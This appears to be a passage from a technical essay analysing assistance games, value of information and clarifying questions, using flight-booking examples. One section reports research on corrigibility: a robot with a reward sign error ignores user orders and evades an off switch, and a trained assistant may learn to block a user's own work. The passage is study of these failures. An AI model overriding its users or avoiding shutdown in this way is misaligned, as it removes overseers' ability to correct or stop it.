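A missing objective does more damage, because the assistant can follow every formula correctly and still fail. In the flight example, suppose a third kind of user needs a refundable fare. Only the compromise flight offers one, so it is worth 7 to this user as well, and the other two flights are worth 0. A fraction q of users are of this kind, and the rest want the cheapest or the earliest flight in the same proportions as before. The assistant's list of objectives still contains only "cheapest" and "earliest".

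The assistant asks, "Do you want the cheapest flight or the earliest?" Users who need a refund, a fraction q of the total, feel obliged to pick one, and the assistant books the flight they name. It expects a reward of 10 but receives 0 from these users and 10 from the rest, for an average of 10(1 − q). If it had not asked, it would have booked the compromise and received 7 from every user.

| Users who need a refund (q) | No question | "Cheapest or earliest?" | The same question with "neither" allowed |
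|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 9.7 |
| 30% | 7 | 7 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 7 | 5 | 8.5 |

The free question lowers the average reward once q exceeds 0.3. The threshold is much lower if a useless ticket also does harm. For example, if a non-refundable ticket is worth −50 to the user who needs a refund, asking is worse than not asking once q exceeds 3/60, or 5%.

A cautious rule doesn't prevent this. Suppose the assistant always picks the flight with the best worst case among the objectives it still considers possible. Before the question, it books the compromise, which is worth 7 under both listed objectives, while each of the other flights could be worth 0. This happens to protect the user who needs a refund. After the reply "cheapest", only one objective remains on the list. The worst case for the cheap flight is now 10, so the assistant books it and the user loses that protection.

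Worst-case rules can also go wrong when the list is complete. *Can free evidence be bad?* by Bradley and Steele (2016) shows that the theorem about free evidence doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, who use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose an assistant knows that the user is equally likely to want the cheapest or the earliest flight, and that the compromise is worth 4. It books the cheap flight, for an average of 5. If it first hears "the same as last time", but has no idea what the user wanted last time, the probability of "cheapest" could be anything from 0 to 1. If the assistant plans for the worst of these probabilities and doesn't decide by tossing a coin, it books the compromise and gets 4. "Different from last time" would have the same effect, so either answer lowers the average result from 5 to 4, even though it was free.

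*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that such losses can't occur if the agent can commit to ignoring the answer. In the flight example, the assistant would have to commit to the cheap flight before hearing the reply. But this helps only an assistant that knows its information is poor, and in the refund example the assistant sees nothing wrong with the reply.

### Questions that leave room for another answer

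Letting users say "neither" fixes most of the refund problem, if the assistant handles the reply sensibly. If its user model gives "neither" a probability of 0 under both objectives, the assistant can't apply Bayes' rule, because it would have to divide zero by zero. If the user model assigns "neither" the same nonzero probability under both, the assistant's belief returns to 0.6 and 0.4, and it books the compromise. The average reward is then 10(1 − q) + 7q = 10 − 3q, which is never below 7. This result depends on the compromise being refundable. In general, the assistant learns from "neither" only that its list is incomplete.

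An open question such as "What matters to you about this flight?" can also reveal what is missing, but only if the user thinks to mention it. If half of those who need a refund mention it and the rest just say "cheapest" or "earliest", the average is 10(1 − q) + 3.5q, or 8.05 when q is 0.3. That is better than the closed question but worse than the 9.1 with a "neither" option. A user may forget to mention refunds when asked an open question but notice that neither of the two choices fits.

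However, the value-of-information formula does not favor open questions. REVOIR simulates one reply for each intent on its list, so it never simulates a reply for an unlisted intent. If the list contains only "cheapest" and "earliest", the formula gives both the open and the closed question a value of 3. If the open question takes more effort to answer, the assistant will choose the closed one.

A catch-all entry, like the "Unspecified" goal in the early version of GOOD, changes the calculation. Suppose the assistant gives probability s to "something else" and assumes that only the compromise would serve such a user well. Its expected value is then 10(1 − s) from the closed question and 10 − 3s from an open one that every user answers fully. The open question is therefore better if its extra burden is less than 7s, which is 0.35 when s = 0.05. No theorem gives the value of s, but developers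 could estimate it from how often real users want something that wasn't on the list.

REVOIR has some protection because the language model can replace hypotheses every turn. Its tests were also easier than the forced choice between cheapest and earliest, because the simulated user said "That is irrelevant", much like "neither", when the background information didn't answer a question. A plain language model has a broader implicit range of objectives and may respond well if the user mentions refunds. But if it asks the same closed question and the user doesn't mention them, it has the same problem.

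### Good questions from a short list

The guarantee for choosing questions greedily covers volume removal but not adaptive information gain. It assumes that the assistant finds the best question each time, and an assistant that uses language would have to find it among all possible sentences.

In practice, wrappers compare a few candidate questions. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes several clarifying questions and labels each with the kind of missing information it addresses. The prompt for each later question includes the earlier ones and their labels, so that the model covers something new. The system then selects from this set according to how much each question reduces uncertainty.

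The volume-removal guarantee would still hold in a weaker form if the search for questions were imperfect by a known amount. If each chosen question achieves at least a fraction f of what the best question would achieve, the 63% in the theorem becomes 1 − e^(−f), which is 39% for f = 0.5. But nobody can calculate f for questions in ordinary language, because that requires knowing the value of the best question, which the model failed to write.

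The proof also assumes a fixed set of hypotheses and measures progress by how much uncertainty the answers have removed. When BED-LLM or REVOIR adds hypotheses partway through, some of that uncertainty comes back, and the proof's total no longer refers to a single set. Adding hypotheses lets a wrapper recover from an incomplete list, but it violates the theorem's conditions.

### Why more answers may not correct a belief

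Bayesian beliefs converge on the true objective because small differences between the likelihoods accumulate. For the true objective θ* and a rival θ,

$$\log\frac{b_n(\theta^*)}{b_n(\theta)} = \log\frac{b_0(\theta^*)}{b_0(\theta)} + \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(a_t \mid q_t, \theta^*)}{P(a_t \mid q_t, \theta)}$$

If the user model is right and the two objectives predict different answers, each term in the sum is positive on average. With enough independent answers, the sum outweighs any prior that gives θ* nonzero probability.

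This calculation leaves out any objective that isn't listed, so the belief converges on the listed objective that fits the answers least badly. Suppose a user who needs a refundable ticket is asked "cheapest or earliest?" in ten different contexts and says "cheapest" six times and "earliest" four times. The assistant assumes that answers are right nine times out of ten, so each "cheapest" multiplies the odds by 9 and each "earliest" divides them by 9. Starting from 1.5 to 1, the odds end up at 1.5 × 9², or about 122 to 1, which makes the assistant 99% sure that the user wants the cheapest flight.

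Robotics researchers ran into this problem before language models became common. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that reward-learning methods assume one of their hypotheses is correct. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep it farther away from her, but distance from people isn't among the robot's possible objectives. The robot takes the push as evidence about something else and changes its behaviour in ways she didn't intend. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) adds that keeping a full probability distribution over the hypotheses doesn't solve this, since all of them may be wrong.

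Bobu and colleagues address this by having the robot estimate how well a correction fits its hypothesis space and learn less from one that fits poorly. In a study with people and a real robot arm, this reduced unintended learning. The flight assistant could run a similar check. If the user really wanted the cheapest flight and answered wrongly one time in ten, four or more wrong answers out of ten would occur only 1.3% of the time. An assistant that detected this mismatch could stop relying on its list of hypotheses and ask an open question. The 99% posterior doesn't show the problem because it compares the two hypotheses only with each other.

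The check needs a numerical model of the user, which a plain language model doesn't provide. A wrapper has one, at least in principle, but BED-LLM gets its probabilities for each answer from the same language model that may have left out the user's objective.

Ma and colleagues state that they do not claim optimality or convergence for GOOD, and that exact inference in their game is intractable. The user's goals can also change during the conversation, so the assistant's belief has no fixed target to converge on. A useful guarantee would have to specify how quickly the assistant notices a change, which the classical theorem doesn't cover.

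### Deference and a wrong sign

Researchers call an assistant *corrigible* if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. According to the off-switch theorem, an assistant that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to let the user stop it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a single programming error can remove this reason even though the assistant is still unsure what the user wants.

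In Carey's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the user knows which. A robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The user tells the robot which to take. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and values the risky option at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Since both values are more than 1, an order to take the safe option looks to this robot like a mistake by the user.

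The faulty robot therefore takes the risky option whatever the user says. In 5% of games, it takes that option when θ = 1, which lowers the average reward by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to obey the switch. If the user orders the safe option and then a shutdown, working robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the switch, the faulty robot takes that route and the loss occurs again.

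Adjusting the robot's rewards is also unreliable. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too, so nobody gets help. Another approach gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expected to get by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

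The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to these games because it assumes that the robot has the correct belief about θ. Carey argues that an off switch should work even if the designers have made a mistake, because those are the cases it is meant for. He recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove the module even if the system's prior or reward function is wrong.

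REVOIR tends to overrate fluent but false drafts, which is a similar weakness. The user's replies change the weights of the hypotheses but not how the language model rates an answer under each one. Uncertainty about the intent therefore can't correct the rating, just as uncertainty about θ doesn't correct the wrong sign.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts Carey's point but notes that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. It examines three premises of the off-switch game that can fail even when the reward function is right.

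If the game lasts 100 rounds instead of one and the user rejects the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut down, the robot does better by staying on and proposing something else in the next round. If the user can also reply "wait", the robot defers again, because a user who still says "shut down" must think that no other action is worth proposing.

The second premise is that the user judges proposals correctly. People find long plans hard to evaluate, so a robot that accounts for this has more reason to overrule them as plans grow longer. Asking about one small step at a time makes the judgements easier but requires more feedback, which makes the third premise, that feedback places no burden on the user, less realistic. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. The optimal robot therefore sometimes acts without asking, although it may still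 stop when told to.

These failures are also usually mild, according to the post. The robots in its examples tend to pause or gather more information, and are unlikely to take an action the user has just rejected. Carey's faulty robot, by contrast, does exactly what the user tried to prevent. So the seriousness of a failure depends on which premise is false, and an error in the reward function is worse than a short delay.

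### A policy for two

The strongest guarantee is about the best pair of policies, one for the user and one for the model. It applies only if the user follows their policy, which a real user has no reason to do.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* drops the assumption that the human and the assistant coordinate beforehand, but its guarantee fits small games best. If each side has M actions, the regret bound for the general algorithms grows roughly as M² × T^(3/4) over T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. A pair can lose at most 1 per round, so the bound is informative only when T is greater than M^8, which is 100 million rounds for ten actions each and 10^16 for a hundred. With a shared table of signals, the threshold falls to M^4, or 10,000 and 100 million rounds. Conversation allows far more than a hundred different messages. The guarantee also requires the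 assistant to see the reward after every round, but a chatbot seldom learns how well its answer served the user.

A small change to the reward can alter the game, even when the aim is only to find a best response to a fixed user model. To make training easier, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded their first house-building assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the player from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

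### What training leaves open

Rohin Shah thinks assistance games describe well what people want from an assistant, but doubts that they show how to build that assistant by scaling up deep learning. Training searches for a program that does well on a loss function, and the theory of assistance games would have to apply to the program it finds. Developers don't know how to make that program keep track of what the user might want, because training only constrains what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs behave identically on those inputs, and only some of them reason as an assistance game requires.

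In the flight example, suppose every user in training wants either the cheapest or the earliest flight. One program keeps a belief about what the user wants and asks a question when the answer could change the booking. Another asks whenever the request contains neither "cheap" nor "early". Both could earn the same reward in training. If a user then writes, "I may have to cancel", the first might identify the compromise flight as the best choice, while the second would still ask about price and time.

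This argument limits what one can conclude from good behaviour, but it doesn't show that training usually produces the second program. The training method also seems to matter. In the flight experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues, only the model that had copied a Bayesian program reliably acted on its decoded belief about the user. Such tests are possible when the objective is a short list of weights, but nobody has a comparable list for everything a user might mean.

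Wrappers avoid part of the problem by moving the decision whether to ask or act out of the network. In REVOIR, the rule for this decision is readable and stays the same on untested inputs. Shah's argument then applies to the components, since a trained network still proposes the hypotheses, simulates the replies and rates the answers. A wrapper guarantees how the assistant uses its listed hypotheses, but not that the list includes a refundable fare.

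A model that reasons in writing and runs code can also show the calculation, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in Filbry and colleagues' protein game. People can then check it for each new case instead of inferring what the network does from its past behaviour. But the model may not do the calculation next time, and in that game the prompt had already listed every hypothesis.

AssistanceZero is a more direct answer to Shah, because its designers decided what some of the network's outputs should mean. One part of the network predicts the probability of each of the ten block types for each of the 1,100 cells in the building area. These 11,000 probabilities replace a list of 10^400 goals. They are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing a block, because the reward counts each cell separately.

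Training compares the network's predictions with the true plan and applies a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If a cell turns out to be stone in 70% of the games that look the same to the network, giving stone a probability of 0.7 minimizes the average penalty. Perfect training would therefore produce the correct Bayesian probabilities for the training houses and the simulated player. In practice, the predictions at first fitted the most recent houses too closely, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a second penalty that kept new predictions close to earlier ones.

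Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a chatbot this way. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden objective would be a written task description. One language model would play the user and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the objective could be a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated user, so that the assistant could earn reward by fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. Because the reward depends on the whole conversation, asking clarifying questions could also increase it.

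This would give a language model the incentives of an assistance game, which standard training on human ratings of single replies doesn't. But AssistanceZero's belief is easy to specify because a house consists of cells with ten options each. A written description of what someone wants has no such cells, and the sketch leaves open what the network should predict instead.
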